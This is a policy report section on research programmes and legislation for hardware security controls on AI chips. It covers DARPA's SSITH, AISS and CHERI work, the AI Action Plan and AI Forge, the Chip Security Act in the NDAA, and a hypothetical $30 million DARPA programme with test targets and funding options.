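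DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the contest and found ten vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high in severity. The teams fixed four during the contest, although the contest's website counts three. None of the 525 researchers who attacked Morpheus broke it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Funded Project Demonstrates Security of Puzzle Protected Computer Processor*.

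Most of the critical vulnerabilities came from how the new hardware interacted with its firmware and the operating system. In one case described in IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, a researcher attacked the firmware that monitored security and stole the Linux password-checking program from a protected area. A guarantee processor could have similar weaknesses, because it would also rely on firmware to enforce its rules.

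The contest was good evidence that the designs made software attacks harder. It could not test them against physical attacks such as TEE.fail, because the researchers could not handle the hardware. SSITH was not designed to stop such attacks, so it addresses only part of the threat to an export control, though an important part, because software attacks are easy to repeat.

Lockheed Martin's entry, HARD, has a structure similar to a guarantee processor's. A set of circuits runs alongside the main processor, monitors the instructions it carries out, and raises an alarm when they resemble an attack. The main processor needs no major changes, so in principle HARD could work with many kinds of processor. In October 2021, DARPA (2021) said that Lockheed Martin would spend about two years turning the design into a physical chip with two Arm processor cores. However, HARD looks for malicious instructions,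 while a guarantee processor would have to recognise forbidden uses of an AI chip, such as a training run above an agreed size, in which the instructions look normal.

It is hard to tell how much of SSITH reached industry. The Pentagon's testing office still described the programme as under way in March 2023, and DARPA has since marked it complete. DARPA's *SSITH* page states that companies have incorporated the technologies into commercial designs, without identifying any. It reports demonstrations on FPGAs but describes finished chips only as the programme's goal. The start-up Agita Labs set out to commercialise Morpheus for servers and small connected devices.

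The testing system may be the easiest part to reuse. The company Galois built it so that many people could attack a processor design remotely before manufacture. DARPA released the system as open source in 2021. A programme on hardware controls could use it to find software flaws early, then give physical prototypes to specialist laboratories.

### AISS

Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) aimed to make it cheaper to design security into chips. Leef, who also ran this programme, said in a DARPA announcement (2019) that a modern chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure. Large chip companies could afford security specialists, but smaller ones often left security out.

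Under AISS, a designer would specify how much security a chip needed and how much speed, power and area to sacrifice for it. Software would then generate the chip in two parts, one for its ordinary work and one for security. The tools covered four threats: side channels, reverse engineering, tampering in the supply chain and malicious circuits hidden in the design.

DARPA chose two teams in May 2020 for its four-year Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) programme. DefenseMirror's *DARPA Selects Teams to Implement Secure Silicon Program* (2020) lists Synopsys, Arm and Boeing in one, and Northrop Grumman and IBM in the other, along with several universities. Synopsys and Arm gave AISS a better route to industry than most defence research has, because Synopsys sells the software many companies use to design chips, and Arm licenses processor designs to much of the industry.

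Few results are public. *CAD for Trust*, a web page by a researcher on the project, reports a proof-of-concept design for a complete chip. The design includes a physical unclonable function, digital watermarks that identify the owner of a design, and *logic locking*. Logic locking adds circuits to a chip so that it works properly only when it receives a secret key. Designers usually use it to stop a factory from making and selling extra copies.

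Logic locking resembles offline licensing, since both make a chip useless without permission. But with logic locking, the manufacturer normally loads the key once, and the chip works from then on, whoever owns it. Researchers have also broken many logic-locking schemes. A licensing system would need to lock the chip again when each licence expires and withstand attacks by an owner with plenty of time to study it.

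AISS would do little for Nvidia directly, because Nvidia can already afford security engineers. It could be more useful to a small team designing a guarantee processor, because the team would get tested security features without having to develop each one.

### CHERI and the path to industry

Defence-funded security features can take a long time to reach the market. SRI International and the University of Cambridge began developing one such feature, CHERI, in 2010 with DARPA funding, and it later became one of the designs in SSITH.

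CHERI protects computer memory. Ordinary programs find data through *pointers*, which are numbers that give a position in memory. If a flaw lets an attacker change a pointer, the program may read a password or overwrite its own instructions. CHERI replaces pointers with *capabilities*, which also record how much memory the program may reach and whether it may read, write or run what is there. The processor checks these limits every time the program uses a capability. A hidden marker shows that a capability is genuine, and the processor removes the marker if a program tries to forge the capability or alter it improperly.

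In 2019 the British government committed £70 million to a programme called Digital Security by Design, with a further £117 million expected from industry. Arm used the programme to build Morello, an experimental processor with CHERI, and began sending test boards to researchers and companies in January 2022. In 2023 the European company Codasip announced a processor design with CHERI that chipmakers could license. Research on CHERI had by then been under way for 13 years, with funding from two governments.

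The delay is partly because CHERI changes how software uses memory, so developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes rewrite parts of them. Chip companies were reluctant to add the feature before there was software for it, and software companies had little reason to adapt their products to chips that did not exist. A hardware control on AI chips would be easier to adopt in this respect, because a location or licence check needs few changes to customers' programs and a handful of companies design nearly all the relevant chips. But CHERI should be easier to sell, because it protects the customers who buy it.

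A programme that started in 2027 and took as long as CHERI would lead to a commercial design in 2040. Development would probably be faster for a control that governments want urgently, but getting to a product would still take longer than a three-year research programme. CHERI could protect the software of a guarantee processor, but it would not stop someone from opening the enclosure or disturbing the power supply.

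The Department of Defense has limited influence over whether companies such as Nvidia build the security features it funds into their chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) explains that the department buys many kinds of chip in small numbers, while developing one advanced commercial chip can cost up to a billion dollars. Even raising an order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would not pay for a modern design. Commercial demand now drives most semiconductor research, and the department has concentrated on security and other specialised needs.

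The US Defense Department's own manufacturing rules have sometimes made its security technology harder to use in commercial AI chips. When companies began investing heavily in AI computing around 2018, the most advanced process available through the department's Trusted Foundry scheme was 90 nanometres, many generations behind commercial AI chips. A security circuit designed for such an old process needs substantial redesign before it can go into a leading GPU, although a separate guarantee processor could use older technology for some of its parts.

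### The search for a dedicated programme

As of early December 2026, no defence agency appears to have publicly solicited research on governing AI chips in 2025 or 2026. This applies to DARPA, IARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the US military), and British and European defence bodies. The nearest public funding for this purpose has come from two civilian sources, ARIA and Longview.

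The Microelectronics Commons has funded similar technology, but for a different purpose. NSTXL's *Call for Projects Now Closed* lists the eight secure-computing topics in the call that led to GUARD and ARC-V. They include sensor electronics, fibre-optic links and defences for networks of varied military devices. None mentions controlling the use or location of AI chips. Two topics dealt with checking that a finished chip matches its design, which could help convince foreign buyers that a control has no back door, but none of the four awards that NSTXL lists from the call was for either topic.

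The network's 2026 call again includes secure computing and AI hardware among its six areas. A team could propose a hardware control under one of these headings, but it would have to show that the work is useful to the armed forces. A tamper-responsive enclosure would be easy to justify, because the military also loses equipment to enemies. Offline licensing would be harder to justify, because commanders would not want a chip that stops working when its licence expires.

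DARPA's *ERI Programs*, a list of its electronics research from several years ago, includes an older programme called Guaranteed Architectures for Physical Security (GAPS). GAPS set out to develop hardware that controls how data moves between computers with different levels of secrecy. Designers could define the rules in advance, and the hardware would physically enforce them. The interlock that Petrie and Aarne propose would do a similar job. But GAPS aimed to keep secret data separate, so it too was not meant to measure or limit AI training.

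The lack of a public solicitation is only moderate evidence that no programme exists. Defence agencies publish calls in many places, and a title such as "SandCastle", one of the eight topics in the Commons call, reveals little about the work. Agencies can also add a task to an existing contract without announcing it. Classified research is possible too, especially on how to break the security of AI chips, because an agency would not want other states to know which attacks work. If such research exists, chip companies do not yet have a design from it that they can use, and outside experts have nothing to examine.

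The table shows what each programme could contribute to a control on AI chips and what a new programme would still have to develop.

| Programme | Component it supplies | Latest known state | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | A separate root of trust that checks conditions before a GPU handles sensitive data | Second-year funding in 2026; aiming for TRL 5 | A GPU that cannot run without the device; sealing and cooling for data-centre chips |
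| ARC-V | A hardened processor to sit beside a commercial chip | Second-year funding in 2026; three-year programme | Enough speed to handle an AI chip's data; rules for AI workloads |
| PoSiP | Ink that destroys a chip | No public results | Reliable sensors to trigger it; proof of safety on hot chips |
| SAMSE | Methods for testing the security of advanced chip packages | No public results | Tests on AI chips, with estimates of what an attack would cost |
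| SHIELD | Cheap identity tags with tamper sensors that need no power | Complete; reached TRL 6 | Remote checks; a way to disable the AI chip; tests against states |
| SSITH | Processors that resist software attacks, and a system for public testing | Complete; DARPA reports commercial use | Protection against physical attacks |
| AISS | Automated design of on-chip security features | Proof-of-concept chip design | Licences that expire; evidence of resistance to a hostile owner |
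| CHERI | Memory protection for the control's own software | Commercial processor design announced in 2023 | Protection against physical attacks; adoption by AI chip companies |

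## What have the White House and Congress asked for?

The White House has asked DARPA for research on making AI models more reliable, and Congress is close to requiring companies to track the AI chips they export. Neither request appears to give a defence agency the job of developing hardware controls.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan* in July 2025, after inviting suggestions from outside the government. IAPS made its proposals for classified threat briefings and a study of location checks in response to that invitation. The plan consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies. It is not a law and provides no money, so the agencies have to pay for these actions from budgets that Congress approves.

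One recommendation is that DARPA lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. "Control" here means keeping a model's behaviour within limits, not restricting the chip it runs on. A robust model keeps working properly when someone tries to trick or disrupt it. The plan justifies the programme by saying that developers often cannot explain or predict what their models do, which makes it hard to use AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

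In a separate passage on chip smuggling, the plan recommends that agencies, led by the Commerce Department, explore using location verification to check that advanced AI chips are not in countries of concern. It does not connect this recommendation with the DARPA programme.

Keeping the two apart makes sense for basic location checks, which need little research, but it leaves out checks that must work against a hostile owner. Commerce can explore the features that chip companies offer, but it lacks DARPA's experience with unsolved technical problems.

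The plan also favours long-term agreements with focused research organisations, the type of temporary team that Longview considered for building guarantee processors. The administration wants these organisations to make scientific discoveries, and the plan does not mention chip security as a possible subject. Someone proposing such a team for hardware controls could still point out that the White House already supports this way of organising research.

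### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched the programme that the plan had asked for on 1 June 2026, under the name AI Forge. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), officials first brought together leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. The result was a report, *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, with 15 research challenges in three areas:

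- **Interpretability.** Researchers would help people understand an AI system's decisions during real operations, not just in routine settings.
- **Control.** Researchers would develop tools that give strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and prepare for keeping human control over more capable systems.
- **Adversarial robustness.** Researchers would design AI that keeps working as intended while an intelligent opponent attacks it.

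DARPA describes all three areas in terms of AI models and the people who use them. Neither its announcement nor the matching one from NSF mentions chip security, location checks or limits on computing power.

A hardware team would probably fit best under "control", because DARPA wants "strong, verifiable evidence" of how models behave. Remote attestation could supply part of that evidence by confirming which model a machine is running. However, as with GUARD, the machine's owner would want the security to work, so the research would not have to deal with a hostile owner.

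DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private industry neglects some of the most important national security problems in AI because they have no immediate commercial use. Supporters make much the same market-failure argument for hardware controls.

University teams will lead the research. A forum of universities, companies and government agencies, run by a non-profit organisation, will choose, fund and manage the projects. The forum is meant to combine academic researchers with the computing power and models of the leading AI companies. This could suit work on finding flaws in chips, since university researchers discovered TEE.fail. It is less suited to building a sealed enclosure for a data-centre chip, which would need a manufacturer.

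DARPA planned to start the forum in summer 2026 but gave no budget for the programme. In June it asked universities to describe within three weeks what they could contribute, so that it could compile a list of interested institutions. This request for information does not commit DARPA to paying anyone. The organisers intend to review the 15 challenges every six months, so the first review should fall around December 2026. They could add a challenge on hardware at any review.

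### The Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill of the same name in the Senate. Both bills would have required the Commerce Department to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips.

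The deadlines became longer as the bill progressed. Rehman, a blogger who compared two versions, assumes that pressure from the semiconductor industry caused this but gives no evidence. By August 2025, an amendment that Huizenga submitted to the US House of Representatives (2025) allowed two years to study improvements to the mechanisms.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The Bloomberg Government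 article adds that the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder the week before had made the issue more urgent.

The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on defence policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment in June 2026. In July, Beijing denounced a plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the NDAA, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

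*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. It merges a version the committee approved on 16 June with one the House passed on 22 July.

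The final bill takes language from three measures, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would push US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act provisions would require businesses to track their chips.

In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence requirement addresses remote use, which location checks cannot detect.

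Shepardson and Freifeld also report that the chip measures gained support after revelations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

The negotiators released the text on 8 December, and the House could have voted on it as early as that week. The bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

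### What the tracking rules would require

Huizenga's June proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the tracking rules in detail. The negotiators may have changed them since. The table shows the proposal's deadlines, assuming the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Commerce begins to assess possible mechanisms, their costs and incentives for using them | 31 December 2026 |
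| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | Late July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules | Late September 2027 |
| 1 year | Commerce issues final rules and requires the mechanisms | End of 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Commerce studies whether to improve the mechanisms | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
| Up to 2 years after a study | Commerce may require the improvements | End of 2030 to end of 2033 |

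The rules would cover data-centre AI chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". The mechanism need not be in the chip, because the amendment accepts periodic inspections, statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and timed replies to a landmark server. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

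Because of this flexibility, the law might produce little new technology. The version the House committee approved in March would have required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires them only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report. If Commerce recommended only inspections for a country, companies exporting chips there would not have to add a location check.

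Rehman criticises the word "periodic", because a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors give short notice for this reason. The amendment would not require surprise visits, though Commerce could still order them.

Some reporting requirements are also left to Commerce's discretion. It "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Without such a rule, a smuggled chip that stops responding might go unnoticed. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require companies to supply the information.

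The amendment does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functions. It gives two examples, a kill switch and *geofencing*, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The amendment does not ban these controls, and Commerce would keep its other export powers. But it leaves out most of the controls that need defence research, because offline licensing, link limits and a guarantee processor that blocks forbidden work would all restrict what a chip can do.

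The bill would therefore mainly require the controls that are easiest to build. That reduces the risk of ordering companies to install something that does not yet exist, but does little to stop hostile owners.

Commerce could also waive the rules, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. It would have to conclude that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand.

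### Research under the tracking rules

The yearly studies are the part of the June amendment closest to a research programme. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, how much these measures would slow the chips, and whether they would create new security flaws. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the protections "at-scale", which matters more for an export control than the cost of breaking a single chip.

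Commerce would have to find a laboratory to attack real chips or rely on published attacks and expert opinion. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are better equipped for this work, but the June amendment gives the Secretary of Defense only a consulting role on the first assessment, the tracking requirement, the later studies and any waiver. The Defense Department's only task of its own would be to report each year on how China's missile force uses AI and American chip technology.

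The amendment also tells Commerce, where necessary, to "identify and support research activities". Its examples are updating descriptions of likely threats, agreeing on definitions for tracing materials and data, improving databases, and finding ways to share information without revealing trade secrets. These would help an enforcement agency, but none involves designing a better enclosure or root of trust. The list is not exhaustive, so Commerce could also support hardware research. However, the provisions that order the studies and research set aside no money for them.

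Commerce's first report would have to identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust, and incentives for that research. It would also have to recommend any changes to export rules that would let companies sell chips with these mechanisms to more countries. The second requirement resembles CNAS's proposal to reward secure chips with easier licences, except that Commerce would only have to make recommendations.

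The studies could still help a defence programme by giving Commerce a reason to use its results, since chip companies are unlikely to use them. Under the June version, Commerce would need evidence on tamper resistance every year from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031. A three-year DARPA programme that began in early 2027 would finish in early 2030, too late for the first two studies but in time for the last two. It could share attack results before it had a finished prototype.

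### Disagreement over feasibility

The bill's supporters have said since May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips exists, but the Semiconductor Industry Association objects that it is untested. Representative Foster says Nvidia's representatives agreed with the supporters in private talks. He recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

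Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he supports the bill and has nothing in writing. It became more believable when Nvidia said, less than three weeks after his interview, that overseas neoclouds would have to use its location software. Nvidia made the announcement in the week Huang was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The company therefore had a political reason to show that it was acting against smuggling, but it would have been risky to promise something it could not do.

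Nvidia may be right about cooperative customers, and the association may be right about a system covering many manufacturers, countries and dishonest owners, which nobody has tested. The association's objection is weaker against the bill's other options, because inspections and company statements are familiar methods. If tracking is untested, that is a reason to fund tests before the final rules take effect, as well as a reason to delay a mandate.

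Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to offline licensing than to location verification, and much harder to make secure. If smugglers could bypass the check, it would mostly burden honest customers. The proposal would therefore give Congress a stronger reason to fund research than the tracking rules do, although the bill may not pass.

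### Authorising research and paying for it

The NDAA is an *authorisation* act, which can create a research programme, set its rules and recommend how much to spend. The Department of Defense can spend the money only after Congress provides it in an *appropriations* act. If the NDAA authorised $30 million for hardware controls and the appropriations act provided nothing, the department would have permission to run the programme but no new money for it.

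The negotiated bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a part on defence research. None of that part's section titles mentions AI chips or export controls, but several of the sections could affect a future programme.

Section 214 covers DARPA's powers to hire experts in science and engineering. A programme on hardware controls would need a manager who understands how attackers break chips, and AI companies are competing for the same specialists. Easier hiring would help DARPA staff such a programme, but DARPA would still have to decide to start one.

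Section 216 would write the department's research security programme into law. Research security generally means protecting research from theft and improper foreign influence. This could complicate a programme on chip controls, because foreign experts may need to examine a design before their governments will trust it. The same part of the bill would extend a limit on funding for basic research with certain academic institutions. A programme on chip controls might have to publish its designs while restricting who could work on them.

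Section 243 concerns a study of the department's semiconductor requirements. If the study found that the armed forces need AI chips that stay secure after capture, a defence agency would have a military reason to fund tamper-responsive enclosures. The study would be less useful for location checks on commercial chips, which are mainly the Commerce Department's concern.

Congress had not finished the matching appropriations bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its draft in mid-November. An appropriation gives an exact amount for a purpose, such as the draft's $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel. But Congress provides research money in large accounts, and DARPA shares one with other defence agencies. Committee reports and budget tables divide these accounts into narrower lines, though a programme costing about $10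 million a year could still be part of a broader line for electronics or computer security.

DARPA could therefore start a programme of this size without a law that mentions hardware controls, provided it fits within a budget line that Congress has approved. A specific instruction from Congress would, however, make it harder for DARPA to choose other priorities. The timing depends partly on when Congress passes the appropriations bill. If the bill has not passed by the start of the fiscal year, Congress usually extends the previous year's funding temporarily, and the Department of Defense generally cannot use that money to begin new programmes.

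## How could a research programme be organised?

Three published proposals describe how to organise a research programme on hardware controls. CNAS would divide the work among several agencies, while IFP proposes a single project with a fixed end. A memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science policy organisation, recommends a consortium of government, companies and universities.

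### Three proposals

In its December 2024 paper, CNAS describes how a design could move from idea to product. DARPA would pay for the riskiest early research, either in a new programme or by building on existing ones such as SSITH. The Microelectronics Commons would then make early prototypes. CNAS thinks the network is suited to this work because HEMs fit three of its six technical areas: secure edge computing, AI hardware and "commercial leap-ahead" technologies. The National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) would support the designs until industry could take them over, and NIST would work on standards.

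This plan assigns an organisation to every stage, but the work must change hands several times, and the later stages are now at risk. CNAS wanted Natcast to issue a call for proposals, but Natcast has closed, and the Commerce Department intends to make NSTC awards mainly through NIST's commercially focused call for chip research, according to AIP. DARPA and the Commons can still do their parts.

The three-year, $30 million programme discussed earlier comes from Ammann and Dalrymple's 2025 IFP essay. Its researchers would build a guarantee processor with an interlock, a tamper-responsive enclosure and a secure way to update the system. They would stop at technology readiness level (TRL) 5 or 6. Companies would then build their own versions from open specifications and work out practical matters such as energy use and maintenance.

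Ammann and Dalrymple would accept either a DARPA-style programme or a focused research organisation. The first can pay competing teams to try different ideas at the same time. The second puts everyone in one team, which should be faster, but $30 million would probably pay for only one serious design. The better choice depends on the component. Competition makes sense for the enclosure, because the best design is still unknown. The guarantee processor is closer to ordinary engineering, and a single team might build it sooner.

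*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much wider programme of government-funded research, covering how AI models behave, the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, and AI agents. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would lead a consortium. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models, and in return they would see results early and could use them commercially. The hardware research concentrates on protecting models and data centres, so a team working on export controls would have to compete for money with research that AI companies want more.

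AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched a year after the memo, looks much like this consortium. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, each project will last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more. The first application round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. If the organisers added a challenge on chip security, researchers could use a project of this size to look for flaws in a GPU's start-up checks. A year would be too short to build and test an enclosure.

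The three proposals are compatible. IFP describes the project, CNAS describes a route from the laboratory to industry, and Kraprayoon describes ways to pay for each stage.

### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA's programme managers stay for only a few years, test promising ideas with small, short-term grants, and are willing to end projects that perform badly, according to *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency.

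Before a DARPA programme starts, its manager has to answer eight questions called the Heilmeier Catechism, after the agency's director in the mid-1970s. *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), DARPA's slides for potential applicants, lists them. The manager must explain what the programme is meant to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who would care if it succeeded, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The manager must also set out "mid-term and final 'exams'" that would show whether the work is succeeding. For hardware controls, the hardest question is probably who would care, because most people who buy AI chips do not want the controls.

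A manager who is unsure about an idea can first pay for a small study called a *seedling*, which DARPA describes as moving a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A seedling on hardware controls could test whether an enclosure can let out the 1,200 watts of heat a B200 produces and still detect someone drilling into it.

The programme would fit most naturally in DARPA's Multi X Office, which was called the Microsystems Technology Office until May (DARPA, 2026). Researchers can already submit short outlines through DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* (2026), until 23 April 2027. DARPA normally gives priority to brief exploratory projects. But it excludes research that would mainly improve existing methods, and it requires every project to lead to a new military capability. One of the office's main interests is hardware that goes beyond CMOS, the technology used in almost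 all of today's chips. A new tamper-sensing material might qualify, but better firmware for Nvidia's GPUs probably would not.

A full programme would have its own public call, on a subject the manager chooses. Deadlines can be short. Under one of its schemes, DARPA keeps calls open for at most 60 days. Each call leads to a project of one or two phases that ends with a prototype. In the Multi X Office, reviewers consider technical merit first, then the contribution to DARPA's mission, and then price. When judging the contribution to the mission, they examine how the team plans to get its technology into use.

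DARPA can pay for one phase at a time and agree the price of later phases in advance. A former programme manager writes in *The DARPA Model* that teams have to meet milestones for a programme to continue. This makes it easier to fund several risky designs, because DARPA can drop the weaker ones before they become expensive.

The Multi X Office pays for this work through *other transaction agreements*, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. These agreements make it easier to hire start-ups and chip companies that do little defence work and would not want to adopt the government's accounting methods for one small contract. Under the office's current call, a traditional defence contractor must pay part of the cost of a prototype agreement unless a less traditional partner plays a significant role. This gives a company such as Northrop Grumman a reason to bring in a chip start-up.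 A successful prototype can also lead directly to a production contract, which would help a military product such as GUARD more than a control for commercial AI chips.

### Which kind of funding suits which stage

Kraprayoon recommends choosing a funding method according to how mature the technology is. Small, fast grants suit basic ideas, and NSF can make them under its existing powers. Kraprayoon cites a finding that more than 10 per cent of projects under an earlier NSF scheme were tied to transformative results. DARPA and IARPA would run larger and riskier programmes. Focused research organisations and purchase commitments would fund work for which researchers can define clear technical milestones, such as securing a whole cluster of chips for training AI models.

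A *prize* costs the government little if nobody succeeds, but competitors have to pay for their own work. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million building an enclosure and has a one in ten chance of winning. The laboratory would need a prize of at least $10 million to break even on average, and that is the most DARPA says it offers. Prizes are better for finding flaws, which can be done cheaply, as TEE.fail showed.

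With a *purchase commitment*, a government promises to buy a product, or pay extra for it, if it meets a published standard. This will not work until someone can write the standard and test products against it. Suppose a control adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $40,000 chip, or $800. Covering this for the first 25,000 chips would require a government to set aside $20 million. That might persuade a small company to manufacture a device that customers add to existing servers. It would have little influence on Nvidia, which can earn far more by selling to customers who do not want the control.

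A *consortium* is useful when companies need to share test results or agree on a standard. DARPA has also used one to spread the cost of a handover. In 2024, it was working with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations organisation, on a consortium called Constellation. An illustration from DARPA shows how funding could move in stages from its own budget to Cyber Command's regular budget over about six years. Hardware controls have no equivalent long-term funder, because no public body has agreed to pay for them after the research ends.

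| Funding method | Most suitable TRL | Best use for hardware controls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grants and seedlings | 1–3 | Testing new sensors and ways to identify a chip without a stored key | Too small to build a full system |
| DARPA programme | 2–6 | Comparing several enclosures and attacking them | Ends before there is a product |
| Focused research organisation | 3–6 | Building one open guarantee processor | May choose the wrong design |
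| Prize | Any level with something to attack | Finding flaws in prototypes and current chips | Winners may be too few to show that a design is secure |
| Consortium | 4–7 | Sharing test results and agreeing on connections between devices | Members may weaken a standard they dislike |
| Purchase commitment | 7–9 | Paying for the first products that meet a standard | Needs a government willing to buy them |

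The readiness levels in the table are approximate judgements, not official limits.

### An illustrative $30 million plan

IFP does not break down its $30 million estimate. Here is one hypothetical way to spend the money. Three teams would each design a tamper-responsive enclosure for an existing Nvidia GPU, with an interlock to inspect the GPU's data. After a year, DARPA would keep the best two. A separate team would attack the designs throughout.

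| Period | Design teams | Independent test team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | Three at $3 million each: $9 million | $2 million | $11 million |
| Years two and three together | Two at $7.5 million each: $15 million | $4 million | $19 million |
| Whole programme | $24 million | $6 million | $30 million |

If none of the designs was good enough after the first year, DARPA could stop and save $19 million.

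A national laboratory or a university research centre with close ties to the government could do the testing. The Multi X Office does not let organisations advise DARPA and compete for research money at the same time, and it generally treats such centres as advisers. DARPA says that, under the office's current call, any it does fund must share their findings with the other teams in a programme. A similar rule here would help the designers fix flaws while they could still change their designs.

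The manager would need to publish the "exams" before the teams started work. These are possible targets:

| Measure | To enter year two | At the end of year three |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the AI chip | Under 10 per cent on a small training job | Under 2 per cent on a job that uses several GPUs |
| Cooling | The enclosure removes 1,200 watts from an electric heater | A sealed GPU runs at full speed for a month |
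| False alarms | None from 30 enclosures in three months | None from 300 enclosures in a year |
| Cost to defeat | The test team fails to open a prototype with a month and $50,000 | More than $40,000 per working chip, estimated for an attack on 10,000 chips |

The false-alarm test is the most demanding. When a group of devices runs without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule gives a limit for the true rate with 95 per cent confidence:

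highest likely rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of devices × years tested)

If 300 enclosures run for a year without an alarm, the alarm rate is probably below one per enclosure per century, which could still be expensive in a large data centre. Showing a rate ten times lower would take 3,000 enclosures running for a year. Most of them could contain a heater instead of a GPU. Engineers could also speed up ageing with extra heat and vibration, but they would then have to assume that faster ageing causes the same faults as ordinary use.

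Estimating the cost to defeat also requires many attempts. In the earlier invented example, each attempt cost $30,000 and half succeeded, so each working chip cost $60,000. If the test team made only ten attempts and succeeded in five, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. The cost per working chip could then be anywhere from $37,000 to $160,000, and DARPA could not tell whether the design had met the $40,000 target. With 20 successes in 40 attempts, the range would narrow to about $45,000 to $89,000, and the design would pass because the whole range is above the target.

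Forty attempts at $25,000 each would cost $1 million, and 40 GPUs at $40,000 each would cost another $1.6 million. The test team could afford this out of its $6 million, especially if it practised on cheaper parts. But it could not afford the $50 million that a state might spend on developing a better attack. The tests would therefore show how well the design resists a small expert team, and people with knowledge of state laboratories would have to estimate how well it would resist a state.

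### What $30 million would not buy

This budget looks tight compared with similar defence projects. The Microelectronics Commons gave nearly $269 million to 33 projects in its first round (Chowdhry, 2024, *DoD Awards First Round Of Projects Through Microelectronics Commons*), an average of about $8.2 million each. NSTXL reports more than $200 million for 26 projects in the second year, an average of at least $7.7 million each. An average project funded in both rounds would have received about $16 million over two years, while a team that lasted all three years of the illustrative plan would receive $10.5 million.

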